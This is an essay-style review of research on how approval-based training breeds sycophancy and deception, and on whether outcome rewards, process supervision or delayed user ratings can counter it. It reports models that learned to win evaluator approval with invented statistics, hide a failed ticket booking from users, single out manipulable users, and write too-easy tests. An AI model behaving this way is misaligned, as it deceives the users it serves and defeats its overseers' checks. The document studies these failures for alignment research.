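*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when training rewards answers that seem right. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the other task, the model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the quick checks people had made in a pilot study.

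The researchers then hired people to judge the answers, giving them three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. These limits applied only to this final evaluation, not to the judgements behind the rewards. After the models were trained, evaluators accepted their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. Evaluators' overall error rates rose by 7 to 16 points. Depending on the setting, they accepted 30% to 47% of wrong answers before the models' training and 48% to 70% afterwards. Some of the new arguments contained invented statistics, and some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

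For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead. These models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often.

The reading experiment has a serious flaw, however. In the ICLR Blogposts post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models had scored answers without seeing the passage, so they couldn't recognise the right one. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

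Chandna and colleagues gave both of them the full passage, switched to a newer base model and had it reason step by step. Training against a general reward model then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It didn't fall during training, though, as it had when they reran the original set-up. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain, but the new model or prompting also made a difference. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other reading experiment. In the programming task, they found milder cuts that affected roughly a third of the problems. Wen's team replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators often lack it too.

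The reply is fair about evaluators, since few raters read a long document before judging an answer about it, but it doesn't explain why the model should also lack the passage. Without the passage, the model seldom had information of its own to go against, so it usually wasn't conforming. The reading results are better evidence that approval can teach a model to argue well for a guess. The corrected version is encouraging for preference training, but it gave the passage to both the evaluator and the model, so it can't show which of them needed it.

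### What carries over to politics and morals

All these tasks have a fact to discover, such as a feature in a table or an answer in a key. Liang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing for pandering, because their chatbot always had the facts and the ordinary version told customers what they hoped to hear. But the customers had requirements rather than opinions, and the researchers didn't compare the chatbot's answers to the same question from people with opposing views, so they couldn't measure whether it tailored its answers to the person asking.

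Liang and colleagues did run a separate sycophancy test from the TrustLLM benchmark, which measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preference changes. Lower scores are better. Llama 3 8B scored 0.685 before either kind of training, 0.700 after ordinary training on shopping conversations, and 0.667 after hindsight training. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are tiny compared with the effects on shopping, and the paper gives no margin of error for them. On TrustLLM's hallucination tests, hindsight training raised average accuracy from 0.44 to 0.50. Hindsight training seems to have made the model somewhat more accurate outside shopping, but not much less likely to follow the user's preferences.

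Hindsight is harder to provide for political questions. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to vote for rent control will probably never learn what their vote achieved, and their existing beliefs may shape how they interpret any later figures. A language model could simulate the result, but if it predicted that rent control would fail, the chatbot would learn to agree with the simulator instead of the user. On a purely moral question, such as whether voting should be compulsory, people could still disagree about what matters even if they had a perfect forecast.

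### The missing experiment

To find out whether better-informed raters reduce political tailoring, researchers could start from a single checkpoint and train copies of it on the same prompts and pairs of answers, changing only what human raters see before they choose:

- the answers alone
- the answers and an uninformative follow-up of similar length
- the answers and the verified facts
- the answers and what happened to users who followed each one

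The second condition is included because any extra material might make raters slow down and think. Comparing the third with the fourth would separate the effect of knowing the truth from the effect of seeing consequences, which the shopping experiment couldn't do.

One set of questions needs to be politically charged but have correct answers. For example, a driver might ask whether an electric car would cost them less to run than a petrol one, given their mileage and local prices. Each question would come in three versions, from a user who sounds left-wing, one who sounds right-wing and one who gives no sign of their politics. Records from households that had already switched could supply the results, so the experiment would not have to wait a year for new bills. A second set of questions would concern values and have no correct answers. Half of the raters should share the apparent politics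 of the user whose conversation they judge, and half should hold opposing views, because a rater who dislikes the user's politics may rate an answer lower for agreeing with the user.

Before training, the researchers would ask the model each factual question many times without any information about the user, and keep only the questions it nearly always answers correctly, so that it has information to suppress. After training, they would ask it questions it hadn't trained on and count how often it makes different factual claims to the left-wing and right-wing users. They would count changes in tone or emphasis separately.

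If 20% of questions show tailoring after ordinary training and better-informed raters cut this to 15%, the researchers would need about 900 questions per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also train several copies per condition, because two training runs on the same data can differ by a few points by chance. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human comparison, four sets of 10,000 ratings would cost at least $40,000, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that trains chatbots.

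If raters reward tailoring because they don't know the truth, tailoring on factual questions should fall in the third condition, and fall further in the fourth if selective truths are part of the problem. If tailoring stays the same in both, raters probably reward agreement for its own sake, and more information won't help. Training extra copies with results attached to 10%, 25% or 50% of the comparisons could test whether honesty returns above some threshold for ρ, as the adviser models predict. The value questions have no verified answers to show raters, so if tailoring fell there too, it would mean that what the model learned from factual questions had carried over.

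## Rewarding answers by their outcomes

A developer can also leave out the rater and compute the reward from the answer's outcome. Sometimes a program can check the answer within seconds, by running code against tests or confirming that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. If the model states the probability of a future event, the developer can score the forecast once it is known whether the event happened. The developer can sometimes also measure a result in the world, such as a student's exam mark after months of tutoring.

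Training on outcomes has gone furthest with proof checkers. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, use it to argue for outcome rewards in general. They object to "human prejudgement", where an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing what it leads to. A model trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton would instead use "grounded rewards", which come from the effects of the action. A health assistant could earn its reward from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. People can also give grounded rewards if they have experienced the result, for example by eating a cake rather than only reading its recipe.

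Their essay reports no experiment, and the successes it cites come mostly from mathematics and games, where fixed rules decide whether a proof is valid or who won. But an exam mark also depends on things other than the tutor's advice, so a student may pass despite a bad tutor. To learn what the advice contributed, a developer would need many students and a comparison group.

### Why exaggeration costs a forecaster

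The rater who was 70% sure that Lisbon is cheap would have rewarded a model for agreeing with her, although the model's evidence supported only a 37% chance that she was right. The developer could turn the claim into a forecast that can be checked later, such as whether the average hotel room in Lisbon will cost less than €120 next July.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the model reports 0.9 to please the rater, it loses 0.01 if rooms turn out cheap and 0.81 if they don't. Its expected losses are:

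- reporting 0.9: 0.37 × 0.01 + 0.63 × 0.81 ≈ 0.51
- reporting 0.37: 0.37 × 0.397 + 0.63 × 0.137 ≈ 0.23

In general, a model that believes a claim with probability *q* and reports *r* has an expected loss of

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

The first part is uncertainty that no report can remove. The second part is zero only when the report equals the belief. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

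The squaring is needed because if the loss were the plain distance between report and outcome, the model would do best by reporting 0, with an expected loss of 0.37, compared with 0.47 for an honest report. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has a similar fault, since it doesn't depend on how confident the model claimed to be. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained on such a reward will be overconfident.

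The Brier score penalizes small exaggerations only slightly. Reporting 0.47 instead of 0.37 adds 0.01 to the expected loss. Individual scores vary by much more than that through chance, so a developer would need around 370 similar forecasts to tell the two reports apart with reasonable confidence. Distinguishing a report of 0.9 from one of 0.37 would take about 13.

Exaggeration also pays again if a rater scores the forecasts that don't resolve. Suppose she gives 0.1 points more for a forecast of 1 than for a forecast of 0, and proportionally for those in between. The report that earns the most then depends on ρ:

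| Share of forecasts that resolve (ρ) | Best report for a model that believes 0.37 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.42 |
| 25% | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.82 |

When the model could only say "X" or "not X", it stopped answering honestly once the proportion of forecasts that resolved fell below a threshold. If it gives probabilities instead, it exaggerates gradually more as fewer forecasts resolve.

### Training on resolved forecasts

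Waiting for the future is slow, but developers can use events that happened after a model's training data ended. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 questions that a program had generated. The reward was the negative of the Brier score. They then tested it on 1,265 later questions, combining seven forecasts for each:

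| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from how often the events happen. Training clearly helped. The model beat o1, which was probably 10 to 100 times larger, but remained well behind the market. Several of the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary method produced the generated questions.

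A proper score doesn't guarantee honest forecasts, because the training algorithm can distort it. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model answer each question several times and scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The standard version also divides that difference by the spread of rewards in the group. When Turtel and colleagues used that version, 39.3% of the forecasts were at most 10% or at least 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron. The model's answer described this as improbable and gave it a probability of 0.000. Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers turned into gibberish. Penalties reduced the gibberish but didn't eliminate it.

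Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, explain mathematically how dividing by the spread of the scores changes the forecast that training favours. Suppose the model's attempts at a question all lie near 0.37. Their Brier scores vary more if the event happens, because squaring magnifies differences between forecasts that are further from the outcome. The division therefore reduces the training update more when the event happens than when it doesn't. If the model believes the event has a probability of 0.37, the formula implies that training pushes its forecasts towards about 0.26 and, once they gather there, towards 0.17. With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious.

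Ye and colleagues left out the division and trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search for news itself and forecast 1,028 events, most of them on several dates before they resolved. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of new questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores sum the errors over all possible answers to a question, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. The untrained model's 0.731 on the first set was only slightly better than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every answer the same probability.

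They also divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from stating a probability that its evidence doesn't support. Training reduced both gaps. An adviser can please people by never looking for unwelcome evidence or by misreporting what it knows, and a reward based on the outcome penalizes both.

Open-ended questions need a different reward. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 50,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model had to give a name and the probability that the name was right. Under their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, a correct answer with stated probability *q* scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scores −*q*².

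Rewarding accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that its average Brier score fell below zero, the score it would have earned by claiming no confidence in any answer. Rewarding the Brier score alone led it to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time. If a guess has probability *q* of being right and the model reports that probability honestly, it earns *q*² on average, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 more than "Unknown". Adding one point for a correct answer raised the average reward for that guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The model still earns the most by reporting its confidence honestly, because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability.

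The result doesn't seem to depend on using the Brier score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tried several scoring rules as rewards, and every trained version had a better Brier score and lower calibration error than the starting model on 965 new questions. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model forecast events that hadn't yet happened and learned from the results over eight consecutive days. Its forecasts generally improved, though eight days is only long enough to learn from events that resolve quickly. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls such rewards "sparse and delayed" and notes that models trained on generated news questions haven't been tested with real money or in expert tournaments.

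These experiments show that outcome rewards can make a model more accurate and better calibrated. They are weaker evidence about conformity, because the prompts contained questions and news but no user opinion for the model to conform to. An easy way to test for conformity would be to add "I'm certain this will happen" to the test questions and measure how far each forecast moves.

### Questions that no result settles

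Many of the questions people most want agreement on never resolve. No later event will show whether abortion is wrong or whether a country owes more to its own poor than to foreigners, so ρ stays at zero for such questions however long the developer waits.

Part of a political question can often be checked against what happens later. Someone who asks whether their city should raise its minimum wage to $20 is asking partly about jobs, and a model can forecast employment a year after the raise. But if the city decides against the raise, the forecast can never be checked, and if the city goes ahead, nobody sees what employment would have been without it.

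A model could also give a left-wing and a right-wing user the same honest forecast, then tell each that it supports their view. The Brier score wouldn't penalize this because it measures only the accuracy of the stated probability. Chandak and colleagues left long-form forecasts out of their training because it is unclear how to grade them. If a developer rewards the probability by its outcome and the surrounding prose by approval, the model still has an incentive to tailor the prose to each user.

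Outcome rewards could still help with questions that can't be checked if honesty learned on checkable ones carried over. Some of it does carry over to other factual questions. After training on forecasts, Chandak and colleagues' model was also better calibrated on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the questions on those tests all have right answers, so the result doesn't show whether honesty carries over to questions that can't be checked.

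For opinions, the best available evidence points the other way. Two of the model families that Yang and colleagues tested, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, went through a stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks after preference training. Higher scores mean more sycophancy:

| Test | OLMo 3 before checks | OLMo 3 after | Tülu 3 before checks | Tülu 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with users' opinions | 81.8% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
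| Giving up correct answers under pressure | 63.8% | 67.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Social sycophancy in personal advice | 87.9% | 86.8% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

OLMo 3's agreement with users rose more in this stage than in supervised fine-tuning and preference training combined. The share of its answers that went against the user's opinion fell from 18.2% to 6.5%. Tülu 3 changed much less, but its agreement with users' opinions had less room to rise.

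Yang and colleagues couldn't establish what caused the rise. They had traced sycophancy in earlier stages by analysing the training answers, but developers release only prompts and rewards for this stage. One possibility is that a checker for maths or code doesn't score the model's opinions, so they can drift in either direction. Another is that the model learns to look in the prompt for clues to the expected answer, including descriptions of the user's politics. Neither explanation has been tested yet. One large rise in one model shows that developers can't assume automatic checks will reduce agreement, but it doesn't show that such checks generally cause it.

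### When one mistake costs more than another

In Prat's model, letting the evaluator see results as well as actions can only help. *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that this depends on both kinds of mistake being about equally harmful. An adviser who wants to look competent and knows that people will see the results tends to choose whatever is most likely to be right. If one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, that may be the wrong choice.

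An invented example shows how. A user describes a symptom that has a 20% chance of being serious. Missing a serious illness costs 10 units, and an unnecessary visit to the doctor costs 1. The expected costs are:

- advising a visit: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- reassuring the user: 0.2 × 10 = 2

Suppose the evaluators never learn the diagnosis but believe that it takes skill to spot danger. An adviser who wants to impress them recommends the visit, which is also the better advice. If they instead learn every diagnosis and count how often the adviser was right, the adviser reassures, because reassurance is right 80% of the time. The expected loss then rises from 0.8 to 2.

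A developer can avoid this by penalizing each error according to the harm it does, subtracting 10 for a missed illness and 1 for an unnecessary visit. But the harm differs between users, and the developer may not know how much. The developer could instead train the model to state the probability and let the user decide. Someone for whom a missed illness is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary visit should see a doctor whenever the chance of serious illness exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, so an honest answer of 20% is reason enough to go. The problem arises mainly when the reward counts only whether a recommendation was right.

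Fox and Van Weelden also find that when one state of the world is much more likely from the start, the evaluator should never observe both the action and its consequences. If seeing the consequences helps her, she does even better without seeing the action. This result doesn't apply directly to AI training, because a developer can choose how much weight to give each and their evaluator can't. But it is a reason to be cautious about adding a rating of the answer to a reward for its outcome. The forecasting example is a simpler reason, since a small bonus for a pleasing number was enough to move the report away from the honest one.

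### When the outcome is the user's satisfaction

Silver and Sutton's list of possible grounded rewards includes error rates and carbon dioxide levels, but also sales, visits and likes. They suggest that user satisfaction could guide which of these signals the model optimizes. Satisfaction is a real consequence of an answer, but a model can raise it without helping anyone.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on approval from simulated users. The model reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when doing so would win their approval. In one task, the tool for booking tickets failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. On political questions, it learned to agree with even the most extreme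 views.

In another task, the simulated users acted on the advice, and their experience affected their later ratings. The model learned to encourage harmful choices that felt good in the short term. The researchers accept that this set-up was unrealistic, but it shows that having users rate advice after acting on it isn't enough if the model can influence what they do and the harm comes after the rating.

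Even when only 2% of users would reward manipulation, the model learned to identify them from hints about their character and manipulate them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss this, and standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase. Using a language-model judge to filter out bad conversations helped in some tasks but led to subtler manipulation in others.

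Language models played the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, so the study is weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial chatbots. However, the starting model had already had safety training and behaved well in most of the tasks, and it stopped doing so after a few rounds of training on approval.

The finding also weakens Silver and Sutton's main safeguard, which is to correct a bad reward when users show concern or distress. They admit that this can't guarantee alignment. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply, goes further and strongly disputes that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such agents follow commands or care about people. The reply seems right here, because users' reactions can't reliably correct a model that has learned to manage those reactions.

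Objective measures avoid the problem only if they capture what the user needs. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a health coach that could search the web, analyse data from the user's phone and send reminders. They compared users' ratings with an objective score based mainly on whether these tools had worked. They estimated that always using a tool would raise the objective score by 0.58 and lower satisfaction by 0.11 for users with good health knowledge and high confidence in their own abilities. For users low in both, it would raise the score by 0.17 and lower satisfaction by 0.43.

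The pilot had only seven users, so these estimates illustrate the conflict but don't measure it reliably. The objective score also didn't measure anyone's health. The coach got full marks for a chart of someone's sleep if it had labelled axes, whether or not the person slept better.

### Judging the reasoning instead

Some researchers would reward good reasoning rather than good results. In process supervision, people or models grade each step of an answer. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark the steps of maths solutions and trained a reward model on the marks (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). This model was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on whether the final answer was right.

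Results can be a poor guide to reasoning because bad reasoning sometimes succeeds. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that reasons badly about a yes-or-no question still has a 50% chance of being right, and when it is, training reinforces the bad reasoning. These lucky answers largely cancel out over thousands of questions, but a developer with a few dozen measured results can't rely on that. A grader who reads the steps can spot a bad argument the first time it appears.

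A second reason is safety. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task strengthens all the steps that led to it, including any that interfered with the measurement. Google DeepMind's MONA (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of whether it is a good step towards the goal. A step that secretly prepares a later gain therefore gets no extra reward when the gain arrives. In one experiment, a model wrote the tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, and MONA prevented this.

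But an overseer who approves steps before seeing where they lead is in the same position as the rater. If she is 70% sure of a claim, reasoning that supports it will look better to her, and she may mark down a correct step that she didn't expect. Silver and Sutton object to training models on human reasoning for a similar reason. They argue that a model that had learned to reason from people 300 years ago might have approached physics only in Newton's terms. Process supervision can therefore reduce cheating without removing the pressure to conform.

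Outcome rewards are safer for forecasts, formal proofs and programs with tests that the model can't change, because the results are hard to fake and a failed attempt during training harms nobody. Judging the steps is safer when the model could tamper with the measurement or win over the person doing the measuring, or when a bad result would be serious. For example, testing advice about drug doses by its outcomes could injure patients.

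The overseer also has to see the relevant steps. In the failed booking, she could catch the lie if she read the tool's error message, but if she saw only the conversation, she might approve the answer as the user did. Checking whether the ticket existed would catch the lie either way.

Developers can also reward the model for the overseer's approval and use outcomes to check her judgment. They could take a sample of cases where the outcome later became known and see whether the steps she approved led to better results than the ones she rejected. If they didn't, developers could retrain her or give her approval less weight. Because individual results would stay out of the model's reward, the model would gain nothing by manipulating a particular measurement. No such sample exists for moral questions, so developers can check only whether the reasoning is consistent and its facts are right.

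## Asking for the verdict after the user has acted

Only Alice can say whether she was glad she booked the trip, and she can say so only afterwards. To use her answer, a developer has to reach her again at the right time and work out how much weight to give her later judgment.

### How BITE asks twice

Alice's two pop-ups come from BITE, a browser extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues built to collect an early and a late rating of the same answer. It works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini:

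1. A language model sorts each conversation into one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel, homework or relationships, or into none of them.
2. If the topic is on the list, a pop-up asks the user to rate the answer on five-point scales for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trust. The user can ignore it.
3. The extension reads the emails the user opens in Gmail and looks for one on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation.
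4. When it finds one, it shows the user the original question and answer and asks whether they would now rate the answer differently.

The email serves as rough evidence of an action, since a booking confirmation suggests that Alice booked something. It counts as a match only if the words it shares with the conversation make up more than half of all the different words in the two together. A confirmation with 100 different words therefore can't match a conversation with 200 or more, even if every word in it also appears in the conversation. An unrelated email can also match if it happens to use the same vocabulary. Even a correct match doesn't prove that the answer influenced Alice, since she may have already chosen the city.

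None of the nine topics is politics, so BITE wouldn't ask anyone to reconsider an answer about rent control.

### What eight people changed their minds about

Eight people, all under 35 and five of them students, used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them twice, an average of 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
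| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

On every quality, most changes went against the answer. Only trust has a p-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed) below the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the five comparisons were independent, there would be a 21% chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.045 or lower by luck.

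The 71 pairs of ratings are also weaker evidence than they appear. Clarity ratings fell in 29 pairs and rose in none, which would have given a p-value far below 0.001 if the Wilcoxon signed-rank test had treated every rating as independent. The reported 0.068 is what the test gives when four people all change in the same direction, so the researchers seem to have compared an average for each person. That is sensible because one person's ratings tend to move together, but it leaves a sample of at most eight people.

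Trust could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to experience. A rating that starts at the top of a five-point scale can only go down, so random changes of mind can look like disappointment. The second pop-up also prompts people to reconsider, and one participant said the repeated questions made her more wary of the chatbot's praise. A comparison group, asked again after 44 hours without any related email, would have helped separate these effects from the effect of experience.

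Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations. Teachers seldom return marks within two days, so many second ratings probably came before the mark, the result that mattered most.

The interviews show more about why people change a rating. An estate agent confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, and one told her it was no longer in force. Another participant followed a recipe (which she hadn't rated through BITE), needed YouTube to make sense of it and ended up with less food than she expected. A teaching assistant read several papers after discussing a project with a chatbot, then raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy.

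A labeller with a search engine might have caught the outdated policy before rating the answer, but the cook had to make the meal to discover how small it was. Late ratings capture both kinds of information, though only the second kind requires waiting until the user has acted.

### Users who regret and users who don't

A much larger collection of ratings shows that people often approve of conversations that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model flagged three kinds of risk:

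- reality distortion, where the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs
- value judgement distortion, where the user hands moral judgements over to the chatbot
- action distortion, where the chatbot takes personal decisions for the user or writes their personal messages

For each kind of risk, conversations where it was moderate or severe got a thumbs up more often than the average conversation. This held across subjects. Severe cases are rare. Even the most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

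Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations with signs that the distortion had happened. Approval was well below average for value judgements and actions. In the larger sample, they found about 50 cases of people who had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to a partner or relative. Many regretted it at once, and some wrote "It wasn't me".

Approval stayed above average in another group of about 50 cases, where people had come to believe false and elaborate conspiracy theories, such as that intelligence agencies were coordinating surveillance of them. They had sent confrontational messages, ended relationships and lost money, and most still believed the theory.

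The low approval for actions is weaker support for late ratings than it seems. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they could recognise harm only if the user described it there. They often identified value judgement or action distortion partly by expressions of regret, and conversations chosen this way will get fewer thumbs up. These cases leave out people who sent the message and were pleased with it, and people who regretted it but didn't tell Claude. The finding therefore shows that people mark an answer down once they recognise a mistake, but not how many of them recognise it.

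That share decides whether a late rating helps. Suppose that 70% of users approve of an honest answer whenever they are asked. A misleading answer gets 90% approval at first, and users who discover the error withdraw their approval:

| Share of approving users who discover the error | Late approval of the misleading answer | Late approval of the honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 70% |
| 22% | 70% | 70% |
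| 40% | 54% | 70% |

Below about 22%, training on late ratings still rewards the misleading answer. It would also favour the misleading answers that users are slowest to see through. For example, an answer that tells a user they are under surveillance, and that their friends will deny it, prepares them to dismiss the most likely correction. In the adviser models, ρ counts the cases in which the evaluator learns the result, so a user who experiences the result but misreads it doesn't add to ρ, however long the developer waits.

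Thumbs ratings don't directly determine a model's behaviour, though. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to pick the best. Users apparently liked disempowering answers, but stronger selection with this reward model made them neither much more nor much less common.

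### When advice hides its own cost

Some advice makes users less likely to see what was wrong with it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026, reports three experiments on personal conflicts. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds.

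| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare sycophantic with non-sycophantic replies. Repair meant actions such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people could draw on their own memories, but even then one short chat had an effect. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

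Participants gave all of these answers in the same session. The experiments didn't track them afterwards, so they can't show whether fewer people apologised, or whether the flattered participants would have lowered their ratings a month later.

There are reasons to doubt that they would. A person who doesn't apologise never finds out how the apology would have gone. If the friend stays angry, the user can take this as further proof that the friend is unreasonable. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which gives the user less reason to reconsider. The friend, who bears much of the harm, doesn't get to rate the answer.

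### Advice that people follow but don't benefit from

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, did follow up with people after they had had time to act on a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the chatbot's instructions varied. The ninth chatted about hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later to report whether they had followed any advice, whether it had made them feel better and how they were doing in general.

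Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. They seemed no more cautious when more was at stake, and 62% of those with the most severe problems still followed it. Right after the conversation, the advice groups had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared, and the advice had produced no measurable benefit over chatting about hobbies.

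The late ratings were more positive. On a five-point scale, people who had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than people who hadn't. But the gap was just as large in the hobby group. People who follow advice may be more motivated to begin with, or they may tell researchers what they think the study expects.

This matters for training because it rewards advice for being followed. Suppose two equally useful answers each earn an extra point when followed, and 80% of users follow the first while 60% follow the second. The first would score 0.2 points higher on average. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice when the chatbot flattered them, although their broader measure of sycophancy showed no clear link. But people don't follow all advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment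 by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

The advice may still have helped. Three weeks is a short time in a career, and a general questionnaire may miss a small improvement, such as a better relationship with one colleague. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies, so the trial provides little evidence about how users would later judge bad advice.

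It does show how easily a developer could misread late ratings. Without the hobby group, the developer would have correctly seen that most people followed the advice, and that those who did rated it more highly and improved more in well-being than other people. But the hobby group showed the same pattern.

### Who replies, and what the reply refers to

Luettgau and colleagues kept nearly all their participants because they had recruited volunteers for a study with two sessions. Ordinary users haven't agreed to come back, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose an answer disappoints 20% of its users. If half of them give up on the chatbot and everyone else replies, only 11% of those who reply will report a problem. If nobody leaves but disappointed users are three times as likely as others to reply, 43% will. A developer who sees only the replies can't tell which has happened.

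Finding the right moment to ask also requires tracking what people do. BITE stores browsing records on the user's computer and asks permission to share only those from between the conversation and the email. Most of the eight participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as approving each web address. The participants had volunteered for a study of their behaviour, and members of the general public may be less willing to let a chatbot company read their email. A chatbot could instead ask "How did it go?" the next time the user returns, which would require less surveillance but miss users who never come back.

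A user's reply may not refer to a single answer. One participant in the BITE pilot used a chatbot's itinerary to choose attractions and hotels, but changed the schedule and checked the prices elsewhere. If he enjoyed the trip, it is hard to say how much the itinerary contributed. Another participant said it was hard to reflect after going back and forth with the chatbot, because there was no single answer to reflect on.

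Preference training normally compares two answers to the same prompt, but a user can act on only one of them. Liang and colleagues avoided this by simulating the purchases at both shops. With real users, a developer could give two versions of a model to randomly chosen groups and compare their average late ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the developer would need about 1,600 ratings per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference. At BITE's rate of 71 follow-ups from 182 conversations, that means about 4,000 conversations with each version. A large company could manage this easily, but it would learn only which version was better overall, not which answers made the difference.

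The developer would also have to wait for the ratings. OpenAI began withdrawing its GPT-4o update three days after release, so ratings collected after two or three weeks would have come too late to inform that decision. The developer can avoid some of the delay by training a reward model to predict late ratings from the conversation alone, then using it to score new answers immediately. But the reward model would have been trained on older versions' answers, and its predictions would become less reliable as training changed how the chatbot writes.

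### Good advice and bad luck

Even a user who sees the result clearly may judge the advice unfairly. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described outcome bias, in which people rate a good decision lower because it happened to turn out badly.

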